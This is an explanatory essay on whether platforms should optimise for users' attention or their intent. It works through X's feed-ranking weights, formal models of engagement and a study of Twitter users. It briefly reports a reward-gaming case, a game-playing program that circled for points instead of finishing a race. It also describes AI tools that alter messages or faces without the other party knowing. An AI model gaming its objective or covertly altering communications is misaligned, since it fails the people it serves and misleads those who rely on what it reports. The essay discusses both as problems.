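# Attention or the user's intent: what a communication platform should optimise

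## The question and the two objectives

A communication platform is a service that carries messages, posts or calls between people, such as a social network, messaging app, email provider or video-calling service. Many platforms now use machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from past data to make predictions or produce text, sound and images. This software chooses which posts people see, suggests wording for what they write, and can alter a face or voice during a live call. Whoever builds such a system has to specify what counts as a good result. One possible objective is users' attention, which a platform can measure from its own records of clicks, replies and minutes spent. The other is how faithfully the system serves what users are trying to do, which is harder to measure and to define.

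A woman has looked after her mother for the third weekend in a row, and her brother has cancelled again. She types, "You never do anything for Mum and I'm sick of covering for you." A writing tool suggests a gentler version: "The weekends are getting hard for me. Could you take the next one?" Suppose she ignores it and posts the original in a family group on a social network. A ranking system determines whether her brother sees the post at the top of his feed, far down it, or not at all. Or suppose she calls him by video. Software could soften her frown and her tone of voice as she talks, and he might never know.

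Whether any of this helps depends on the aim. If the aim is to keep the brother and sister on the platform, her first draft may be the better message, because a row can produce many replies. If the aim is to get her a free weekend, the gentler message is probably better. But if she most wanted her brother to know how angry she is, the gentler message doesn't achieve that.

### Objectives and proxies

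An objective is the quantity that developers train or tune a system to make as large as possible. In a typical training run, the software makes an attempt, a formula scores it, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the system's internal settings so that similar attempts will score higher. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times, so the objective has to be a number that is available for each attempt. Someone editing a friend's letter can ask her what she meant, but a company with hundreds of millions of users cannot have an employee ask after every message whether it went well, so it relies largely on what its servers already record.

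Platforms usually record a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. Exam marks, for example, are a proxy for learning. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) explains that it is very difficult to write down an objective that captures everything people care about, so a system will probably optimise for something close to it. He adds that maximising even an almost-right proxy can be disastrous for the real goal. One of his examples is a program that researchers trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The program went round in circles, ran up a high score and never finished the race.

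The same gap appears in the quarrel. Whether she accepted the suggestion is often a decent proxy for whether it matched what she meant. But she may have accepted it because it was late and tapping is quicker than typing.

### Selecting, editing and speaking

A system can alter a communication by selecting, editing or speaking. Selecting determines who reads a message without changing its words. Its best-known form is feed ranking, which scores candidate posts and shows the highest-scoring ones first.

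Editing changes the message itself. WhatsApp's *Get the Tone of Your Message Right with Private Writing Help* (2025) describes a real feature that closely resembles the tool in the quarrel. The user drafts a message, taps a pencil icon and gets rewrites in styles such as professional, funny or supportive, which she can use, edit or ignore. The feature is off by default. Gulf News' *New WhatsApp feature* reproduces a demonstration in which the tool turns a plain request not to leave dirty socks on the sofa into a joke. Recipients get no sign that AI helped with the wording, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp introduces AI Writing Help*. Filters that change a face or voice during a call are also a form of editing.

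A system speaks when it composes messages and takes part in the exchange. It can do this in a person's name, as an automatic birthday greeting does in a small way, or in its own, as a chatbot does when it answers questions.

*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines its subject as communication between people, through some medium, where software acts for one of them by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" in pursuit of that person's goals. The definition covers systems that edit a person's messages or speak for them. It leaves out assistants such as Siri, which represent no other person. It also leaves out feed ranking, because Hancock and colleagues thought a category that included every ranking and filtering algorithm would be too broad to guide research. This exclusion makes the definition less useful for choosing between attention and intent, since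 the attention objective is most closely associated with feed ranking.

Hancock and colleagues describe such systems along several dimensions, two of which matter most for what follows. Magnitude is how much the system changes the message, from a corrected spelling to an entirely new text. Autonomy is how far it can act without the sender's supervision. (Another of their dimensions is the "optimization goal", such as making the sender appear attractive, trustworthy or dominant, so the question of objectives was part of the field from early on.)

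Aoyama, Chujo and colleagues (2025), in *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication*, sort existing systems into four groups using the two dimensions. A grammar checker makes small changes that the writer approves. Gmail's Smart Reply makes a large change by supplying whole answers, but the user still picks one. In an example of high autonomy, one research team modestly altered people's facial expressions in video conferences without notifying them. Almost no existing systems made large changes without the user's approval, and Aoyama and colleagues built a prototype that does.

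In the design by Aoyama and colleagues, Alice and Bob each chat with a software agent that stands in for the other, instead of messaging each other directly. When Alice mentions that she went to the cinema, the agent she chats with extracts that fact and passes it to Bob's agent, which brings it up with him at a suitable moment, in its own words. Designers choose what the agents extract. For two people who tend to shout at each other about politics, the researchers propose agents that leave out the emotional outbursts and convey only the core arguments, with empathy.

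The size of a change is a poor guide to how much it matters. A complete rewrite may keep the sister's meaning intact if she reads and approves it, while a slight softening of her expression on a video call that she never sees could give her brother the wrong idea of her mood.

### The attention objective

The idea that attention is the scarce resource in communication goes back to *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. Simon argued that information consumes its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). He added that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. For example, someone who spends ten seconds posting to a group of forty people also takes up some of everyone else's time.

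The line has become a standard starting point. In *Attention and Organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien use it to open their discussion of how firms direct their members' attention. Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024) use it as an epigraph to *Push and Pull*, a mathematical treatment of online platforms. But Simon wanted designers to preserve attention, which conflicts with much of what later developed around the line. He thought a good information system reduces the time a manager has to spend receiving information. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, highlights Simon's cautionary tale of a foreign office whose teletype machines fell behind whenever world events were lively. The office replaced them with much faster printers, and apparently nobody asked whether the minister and the officials could cope with the extra paper.

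An attention objective starts from the same scarcity but rewards a system for winning more attention. In practice, developers build it from engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Platforms measure some of this engagement after it happens and predict some of it, because they have to choose what to show before anyone has clicked on it. Engagement is only a proxy for attention, since the time recorded may include time when nobody is looking at the phone. Attention may in turn be a proxy for something else, such as the user's satisfaction or the company's advertising income.

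Wojtowicz and colleagues give a general formula for the value that a ranked list has for the person reading it:

$$U = \sum_n \delta_n \, u_n$$

Here $u_n$ is the value to the user of the item in position $n$, and $\delta_n$ is a discount that shrinks down the list because people pay less attention to lower items. A widely used discount, $\delta_n = 1/\log_2(n+1)$, gives the first position a weight of 1, the second about 0.63 and the third 0.5. If three posts are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the user, showing them from best to worst gives a total of about 4.76, and the reverse order gives about 3.76. A ranking system that maximises $U$ will therefore put the best post on top.

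The disagreement is over what $u$ should measure, not over the arithmetic. A platform cannot observe value, so it commonly infers value from behaviour. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a *revealed preference*, and one that a person reports when asked a *stated preference*. Wojtowicz and colleagues base their own measure on revealed preferences, but they concede that this leaves open how closely people's attention tracks their well-being. They give attentional addiction and engaging but divisive content as cases where the two seem to diverge. The formula is an attention objective if $u$ is predicted clicks, and an intent objective if $u$ is an estimate of how far each post serves what the reader came to do.

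### The intent objective

Intent is what a person is trying to achieve in a communication, as they would describe it on reflection. An intent objective rewards a system for how closely its output matches that intent. OpenAI states this aim for a commercial product in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), writing that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for". OpenAI also says there that it checks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. This is the company's description of itself, and a return visit is a recorded user action, just as a click is. An intent objective needs proxies too, and some of the convenient ones are forms of engagement.

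Another question is what exactly the system should be faithful to. Gabriel distinguishes six things that people conflate when they talk of AI doing "what we want". In the quarrel, the writing tool would behave noticeably differently depending on which one it followed.

| The system follows | Gabriel's meaning | In the quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | She asks for "supportive", and the rewrite is so supportive that the complaint disappears |
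| Expressed intentions | What the person intends it to do | The rewrite drops the insult and keeps the complaint |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | She usually picks the funny version, so the tool offers a joke |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Her brother is ill; had she known, she would have asked how he was |
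| Interests | What is objectively good for the person | The tool suggests sleeping on it |
| Values | What the system morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | The tool gives weight to honesty, and to the brother |

Gabriel finds problems with each. Following instructions literally can produce results the person didn't want, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Following intentions avoids this, but people can intend things that are irrational, misinformed or harmful. Revealed preferences are practical to use because the data already exist, but many different sets of wants could explain the same behaviour. People also reveal preferences for things that hurt them, for control over other people's lives, or for very little, because hardship has taught them to expect no more. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an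 emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for aligning AI with what people value, even though existing systems rely heavily on preferences inferred from users' clicks.

Using informed preferences corrects some of these errors, but someone has to design a filter, because nobody can observe what the sister would choose if she were better informed. Full information also wouldn't remove her spite, if she feels any. Serving people's interests rules out helping them harm themselves, but something can be in a person's interest without their being entitled to it, as in Gabriel's example of theft. He ultimately favours values, in the form of principles that let people direct the system within limits, and he grants that this raises the questions of which principles to use and who picks them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his notion of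 values is too vague to put into operation. It instead defines values as the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely means to something else, which at least gives researchers something to ask users about.

Intent, defined as what the person would say on reflection, is closest to Gabriel's expressed intentions, though it also draws slightly on informed preferences. This definition allows for the sister's second thoughts, but it doesn't assume she knows facts she doesn't, or replace her purpose with what would be good for her.

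Even then, a single message can carry more than one intent. Aoyama and colleagues cite Warren Weaver, who extended the mathematical theory of communication to human conversation and distinguished three levels of success: whether the symbols arrive accurately, whether the meaning does, and whether the message has the effect the sender wanted. The sister wants her brother both to understand that she is furious and to take next weekend. A softened message may well do better on effect and worse on meaning. Aoyama and colleagues openly accept this trade-off, and write of "abandoning" correct transmission where doing so serves the goal of the conversation. Designers who claim that their system is faithful to the user's intent have to decide which level they mean.

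### Sender and recipient

Most of this theory is about a single person. Gabriel says that his six distinctions mainly concern one person and one agent, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to focus on the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single human operator. But a communication has at least two users, the sender of a message or expression and its recipient, who may want different things from the same system.

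Two apps for separated parents soften hostile messages, one for the sender and the other for the recipient. OurFamilyWizard flags heated wording in a draft and suggests a calmer version, which the sender can refuse. The company promises that its assistant keeps the writer's meaning and makes the message sound calm and neutral, but it is hard to do both when the writer means to express anger. BestInterest, by its maker's description, filters and neutralises emotionally charged messages from the other parent before the user sees them. The other parent doesn't need to have the app or agree to this. Even if both apps produce much the same mild sentence, a sender using OurFamilyWizard has chosen it, whereas a sender whose message passes through BestInterest may believe the recipient read the original.

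Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the same tension on platforms generally. They call the person allocating attention the agent and the person who wants some of it the advocate, and measure separately how much value a platform delivers to each. Both can gain, as when an unexpected email turns out to be welcome. When their priorities conflict sharply, no arrangement gives both the most they could have. Whose priorities should then prevail is a moral question. It is easier to overlook with an attention objective, because the minutes the brother and sister spend can be added into one total, while her wish that he should feel her anger and his wish to be left in peace cannot.

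## How a feed is ranked for attention

Early social media feeds showed the newest post first. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* points out that this order is easy to build and easy for users to understand. But most people stop scrolling long before the end. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023), Instagram's users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016. The order therefore largely determined which posts they saw.

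Narayanan, a computer scientist, describes a design that nearly all large platforms now share. A quick first step narrows the posts to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one, and the platform ranks them by that likelihood, with some adjustments. The predictions depend mostly on past engagement by similar users with similar posts. Users count as similar mainly if they engaged with the same posts in the past, and posts count as similar mainly if the same users engaged with them. The system can therefore work without any information about why someone liked a post.

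### From candidates to a feed

The most detailed public example is the "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter), which users see by default when they open the app. X (2026) describes the stages in the documentation for its code, which it first released in January 2026 and updated in May.

When a user opens the feed, the software fetches her recent likes, replies and other actions, along with the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers candidate posts. A system called Thunder supplies recent posts from the accounts she follows, while another called Phoenix searches for posts from accounts she doesn't.

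To search, Phoenix turns the user's history into a list of numbers and each post into a list of the same length. It multiplies each number in the user's list by the number in the same position in the post's list, then adds the results. A higher total means a closer match. If the lists had only two numbers, the total for a user at (0.9, 0.1) would be 0.74 with a post at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 with a post at (0.1, 0.9). The small demonstration model that X released uses lists of 256 numbers.

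Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked, and posts containing words she has muted. Muting a word is a stated preference, and here it overrides whatever the model would have predicted.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, makes the predictions for the remaining posts. X adapted its transformer from Grok-1, a language model by Elon Musk's company xAI. The model takes in the user's history of actions and a set of candidate posts, then estimates the probability of each action the user might take on each post. X built it so that the predictions for a post, and therefore its score, do not depend on the other posts in the batch. As a result, the model cannot account for repetition, so a later step lowers the scores of further posts by the same author.

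Finally, the software sorts the posts by score, keeps the highest and checks them for spam, violence and deleted content. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one programmer's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, a few thousand candidates become 50, and 35 of those reach the user. The other 15 are spares in case the last check removes some.

### The scoring formula

The score that determines the order is a weighted sum:

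$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a \, P(a)$$

Here $P(a)$ is the predicted probability that this user will take action $a$ on this post, and $w_a$ is the weight the company gives that action. The score replaces $u$, the value of a post to the reader, in the earlier formula for a ranked list. X's May documentation lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author and dwelling on the post. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that the user would probably report ranks lower.

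Twitter's weights from 2023 make for a simple example. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, figures that *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* traces to the company's own machine-learning repository. (CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* gives a different figure, with one reply worth 27 retweets. Twitter revised the published weights soon after releasing them, which may explain the difference.) Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a user will like Post A and a 1% chance that she will reply to it. For Post B it predicts 4% and 3%. Ignoring all other actions, the scores are:

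- Post A: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185
- Post B: 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.02 + 0.405 = 0.425

Post B ranks higher than Post A, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. In the quarrel over the weekends, Post A could be the gentle version of the sister's message and Post B the furious one. The reply term is the same whether her brother would answer with an apology or an insult, and the formula has no term for whether she gets her weekend off.

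### Why the weights are a choice of values

In the example, Post A leads by six percentage points on likes and Post B leads by two on replies, so Post A would come first if a reply counted for less than three times as much as a like. In Twitter's 2023 formula, a reply counted for 27 times as much. Data about users, such as how often they reply, cannot show how much a reply ought to count. Engineers can tune the weights by experiment to raise some other number, such as how many users return the next day, but somebody still has to choose that number.

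X published a new set of weights in August 2026. The middle column below lists them as reported in Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*. A 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 points to a post's score, and the last column shows how likely each action must be to raise or lower the score by the same amount.

| Predicted action | Weight | Probability that moves the score by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
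| Like | 0.5 | 10% |
| Repost | 1 | 5% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% |
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 0.25% |
| Block the author | −31 | 0.16% |
| Mark "not interested" | −43 | 0.12% |
| Mute the author | −59 | 0.08% |
| Report | −234 | 0.02% |

With these weights, Post A scores 0.10 and Post B scores 0.17, so B still ranks higher. But if the model also predicted a 1-in-2,000 chance that the user would report Post B, B would lose 0.117 points and fall below A.

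*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula multiplies each weight by a prediction about one viewer and doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. People on X were therefore wrong to claim, after the release, that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). According to a comment in the code, the weights also partly correct for how common each action is. Reports are so rare that they would hardly affect the ranking without a very large weight. Because a weight reflects both how much X cares about an action and how often it happens, nobody can read the company's priorities straight from the table.

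One clear choice is whether to reward a post for the time people spend looking at it. Narayanan noticed that the 2023 formula seemed to leave this time out, and he approved. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, he argues that rewarding such involuntary attention promotes trashy posts that people can't help staring at but would never share. The August 2026 formula gives 0.004 points for each predicted second of viewing, so ten seconds counts as much as an 8% chance of a like.

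A platform also chooses whose replies to encourage. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August 2026 that the prediction of replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. He said that X had responded by giving predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts, and that ragebait had fallen sharply. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduces his statement. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the published code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large, not 15 times. The evidence that ragebait fell is Bier's word, and Engadget's reporter wrote that his own feed suggested otherwise.

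The change may well favour friends over provocative strangers, but it doesn't distinguish a friendly reply from a hostile one. If the brother and sister follow each other on X, her furious post's score rises from 0.17 to 0.62, while the gentle one's rises only from 0.10 to 0.25.

X also adjusts the scores after adding them up. These adjustments reflect the company's decision to give variety, familiar accounts and new authors some weight of their own, apart from predicted engagement. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps about 44%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow keep 75%. X can also lift a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place.

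### What the platforms disclose

X did not publish its ranking weights until August 2026. In January, Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that the release did not appear to include them, and the May documentation gives the formula without the numbers. The August release was 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights, Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would exploit them.

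The published numbers also go out of date quickly. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, found that the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in a later release. By his reading, the weight for a like had meanwhile risen to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79. The ratio matters more than the raw weights because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the order of posts unchanged.

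Even with an up-to-date list of weights, an outsider couldn't tell which posts spread. The probabilities come from a model trained on users' private behaviour, and Narayanan doubts that platforms can release such models without violating users' privacy. Anyone can run the pipeline on a small scale with X's demonstration model, but a different model ranks the live feed. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, argues in the Leibniz-HBI piece that the new code therefore reveals less than the old. Earlier versions contained lines about Musk's posts and about Republicans and Democrats, but any such slant could now be inside the trained model, where readers of the code can't see it.

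A post's reach is hard to work out from its ranking score. In a simulation by Narayanan, making users 10% less likely to see a post barely changed how far it spread through a network, but a 20% reduction cut its reach to a tenth, because too few people saw the post to keep passing it on.

Other large platforms disclose less. In early 2026 X was the only major social network to have opened any of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Meta describes Facebook's predictions in broad categories, such as what a user will do with a post, how long she will look at it, and how other people will respond if she comments on or shares it. Much of what outsiders know about the weights in Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric comes from leaked documents. TikTok says in its documentation that watching a video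 to the end is a strong signal, but Narayanan found that outsiders knew less about its algorithm than about those of its main competitors.

### Why platforms chose engagement

Engagement is a proxy for larger goals, such as advertising income and satisfied users. According to Narayanan, platforms use it because none of these goals helps a computer decide which post to show someone next. A platform has no good way to trace a user's happiness next year to one post she saw this afternoon, but it learns within seconds whether she liked the post, replied to it or scrolled past.

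A platform also collects information about users' reactions in enormous quantities. Narayanan imagines someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos for 20 seconds on average and skipping half of those that appear. TikTok would have a record of her reactions to more than half a million videos, far more than any survey could collect.

Because engagement data arrive so quickly, a company can test a new ranking within days by showing it to a random group of users and comparing their clicks or viewing time with those of users who still see the old one. It can also use machine learning for much of the ranking. Around 2010, Facebook's engineers set weights by hand for whole types of post, such as ranking photos above text. A model trained on engagement can instead learn that one user prefers photos and another prefers events.

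Platforms have a commercial reason to rank for attention, because an engaged user is more likely to return and see more advertisements. Edelson argues more generally, in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, that social media companies' business models drive the design of their feeds, and that the safest choices are not always the most profitable.

The system has to correct engagement data for a post's position in the feed. People pay more attention to posts near the top, so a click on the first post is weaker evidence of interest than a click on the sixth. Predictions of engagement are also poor for any single post. Narayanan reports that on most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with little more than 5%. He attributes this more to the unpredictability of people than to the quality of the algorithms.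 Across millions of users, though, the same predictions work well for finding posts that many people will respond to and for matching niche posts with the few who want them.

A platform that ranks by engagement has to choose which kind to measure. Before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails became ubiquitous. It then switched to expected watch time, which credits a video with only one minute if the viewer leaves after a minute. This made clicks that led to little viewing less valuable, but it also gave video makers a reason to keep people watching as long as possible.

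## Why attention is an unreliable sign of what people want

Viewing time shows that someone stayed, but not whether she was glad she did. A long session can mean that she was enjoying herself or that she meant to put the phone down half an hour earlier.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that he loves them and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping, even as he eats, that somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl held salad, the host could refill it without worrying. The researchers argue that platforms which infer wants from behaviour can make the host's mistake, giving users more of what they find hard to resist in the belief that they want it.

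### Two selves in one session

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model of a person going through a feed, in which two selves share control of her session. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while the reflective self thinks ahead and wants to leave once the feed is no longer worth the time. (The researchers call them system 1 and system 2, psychologists' names for fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.) If an item appeals to the impulsive self, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue.

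Four quantities determine how the session goes:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she still wants more.
- $W$ is the value of what she could have done elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- $p$ is the chance, after each item, that the impulsive self carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

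The session has two parts. In the first, she is getting something out of the feed. Her chance of having had enough after any item is $1-q$, so this part lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each item leaves her better off by $v-W$. In the second part, further items are worth nothing to her, but she can't leave until one fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The chance of at least one extra item is $p$, the chance of at least two is $p^2$, and so on, which adds up to an average of $p/(1-p)$ extra items. Each one costs her $W$, the value of the time. Putting the two parts together gives:

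$$\text{expected benefit} = \max\left(\frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p},\; 0\right)$$

$$\text{expected session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The user's benefit never falls below zero because her reflective self decides whether to open the app. If she expects using it to leave her worse off, she stays away, and both the benefit and the session length are zero.

Suppose that $v=2$ and $W=1$, so an item she wants is worth twice as much as the time it takes. The results for different values of $q$ and $p$ are:

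| $q$ | $p$ | Session length (items) | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10/11 (about 0.91) | 20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Over the first five rows, the feed gets harder to put down but no better. When $p$ reaches 10/11, she views ten items she wanted and ten she didn't, and the unwanted items cancel out everything she gained from the others. If $p$ goes any higher, she quits. A platform that kept raising $p$ would see sessions grow from 10 items to 20 and then suddenly disappear. Kleinberg and colleagues compare quitting this way to going "cold turkey", and remark that people who publicly announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

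In the last row, the platform has improved the feed. It doesn't tempt the impulsive self, but it holds the reflective self's interest for twice as long, so her benefit doubles from 10 to 20. Yet the average session is 20 items, the same as when she got no benefit. A company that compared session lengths in an experiment would count both changes as equally successful.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make its users as well off as possible but has no data except their behaviour, so the result does not depend on the platform being greedy. A charity that built a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed would have the same problem if its only data were the user's activity.

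### When a longer session is a good sign

A platform shouldn't respond by making its feed as dull as possible, because gripping posts are often better. Suppose that $v$ rises with $p$, from 2 when $p$ is zero towards 3 as $p$ approaches 1, and that $W=1$ and $q=0.9$ as before. The user does best when $p$ is about 0.68. She views about 12 items and her benefit is about 14.7, compared with 10 from a feed with no pull. Up to that point, session length and benefit rise together. But a platform that maximises session length will raise $p$ to about 0.95, where she views nearly 30 items and gains nothing.

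Attention can be a misleading sign of what people want even when they have perfect self-control. Someone who wants to fix a dripping tap may sit through a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If the series has $v=1.4$, $q=0.95$ and $p=0$, she watches 20 items, compared with 10 on the original feed ($v=2$, $q=0.9$, $p=0$), but her benefit is 8 instead of 10.

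Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the feed with the longest sessions isn't the one that serves the user best, then it is either more moreish than the best feed or holds her interest for longer with less valuable items. They also prove that if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result they could have. Whether attention is a good proxy therefore depends on what content the platform has, and the platform can't determine that from session lengths.

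The model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't estimate $p$ or $q$ for any real platform. They treat every item as an independent draw from the same pool and assume the user's tastes stay fixed, which rules out habits that build up over months. They also assume she can judge accurately how much a visit will benefit her. Someone who underestimates how hard it will be to stop could keep opening an app that leaves her worse off, so the floor of zero may be optimistic. But real platforms record more than session length. Muting an author, for example, is probably more often deliberate than lingering over a post.

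### A user with no impulses

Self-control wouldn't necessarily protect users from a platform that optimises only for attention. In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2022) model a fully rational user. She wants information to help her make a decision, draws the correct conclusions from what she reads, and can leave at any time. The platform profits from her attention and chooses what information she sees and when. Hébert and Zhong prove that if the platform maximises engagement, she ends up no better off than if she had decided without any information.

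The paper's numerical example can be pictured as a user choosing between two laptops with no idea which is better. The right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1, so a guess is worth 0 on average. Each unit of time she waits subtracts 2 from her payoff. She can take in only so much at once, so more conclusive information takes longer to arrive on average, and the platform must trade speed against depth.

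If the user controlled the feed, she would choose information that is right about 73% of the time and takes about 0.11 units of time to arrive. Her decision would be worth 0.46 on average, and waiting would reduce that by 0.22, leaving her a net gain of 0.24. The platform prefers to give her information that is right about 92% of the time but takes about 0.40 units to arrive. Her decision would then be worth 0.83 on average, but waiting would reduce that by 0.81, leaving her a net gain of only 0.02.

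That is still slightly better than guessing, so she waits. If nothing useful has turned up after a while, she is in the same position as when she started, so waiting is still the better choice. The platform can therefore make the information even slower and more conclusive until her gain falls to zero. Hébert and Zhong interpret this as a feed of mostly irrelevant posts with an occasional very informative one. The user also ends up with more extreme beliefs than she would have chosen, which they loosely compare to a "rabbit hole".

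This problem differs from the one with the crisps. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the platform tries to serve its users but misreads what they want, so understanding their impulses better would help. Here the platform knows the user's preferences perfectly and uses that knowledge to keep her waiting. Learning more about her wouldn't help her unless the platform also changed its objective.

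Hébert and Zhong's result depends on strong assumptions. Their platform can shape the entire flow of information, which they describe as what platforms aim for with unlimited data and computing. They show that a user can keep some of the gain when the platform has fewer kinds of information to choose from. In one version, where her beliefs can change only gradually, so no single post can settle the matter, she may keep all of it. They also model her enjoyment of the feed only as something that makes waiting less unpleasant, so the result fits a person looking for an answer better than one relaxing after work.

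### What Twitter's users thought of their feeds

Neither model can show how far real feeds depart from what people want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023.

Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their personalised feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. The extension covered the page so that participants couldn't read the tweets in advance. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed in random order. For each one, they judged which emotions the author was expressing, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If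 they considered a tweet political, they also rated how partisan it was, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side (their "out-group"), and how it made them feel about each side.

The newest-first feed is a useful comparison because people choose whom to follow. If the tweets in the engagement feed were angry only because users follow angry accounts, those in the newest-first feed would be equally angry. The table gives the average difference between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings vary from tweet to tweet. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

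| What participants rated | Engagement feed compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the out-group | −0.17 SD |
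| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Milli and colleagues registered their main predictions before collecting the data, and these results held up after they corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Contrary to one prediction, the engagement feed left readers feeling more of every emotion measured, including sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back.

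The last two rows are the most relevant to whether attention shows what people want. Overall, participants liked the engagement feed slightly more than the newest-first one, so predicted engagement carried some information about their wishes. But the advantage was tiny for a system Twitter had built to find the right tweets for each person, and with political tweets, the ranking did worse than showing the newest first. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so a company looking only at usage would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

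The differences may not be the same on X today, which uses a newer model and different weights. Participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They had to consider every tweet in turn, whereas someone scrolling normally would skip most. Because the researchers took a single snapshot, they can't say whether the worse feelings about the other side outlasted the survey.

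Milli and colleagues then built a feed from people's answers. They took the roughly twenty tweets that each participant had rated, scored each one 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, −1 if they didn't and 0 if they were indifferent, and kept the ten with the highest scores. The tweets in this feed were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in Twitter's feed, and they left readers happier.

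The feed based on stated preferences was less hostile, but the way it became so counts against the hope that stated preferences will bring people together. Nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers also found no significant difference between this feed and Twitter's in how readers felt about the two sides. Even when people think carefully about what they want to read, they may still choose tweets that attack their opponents.

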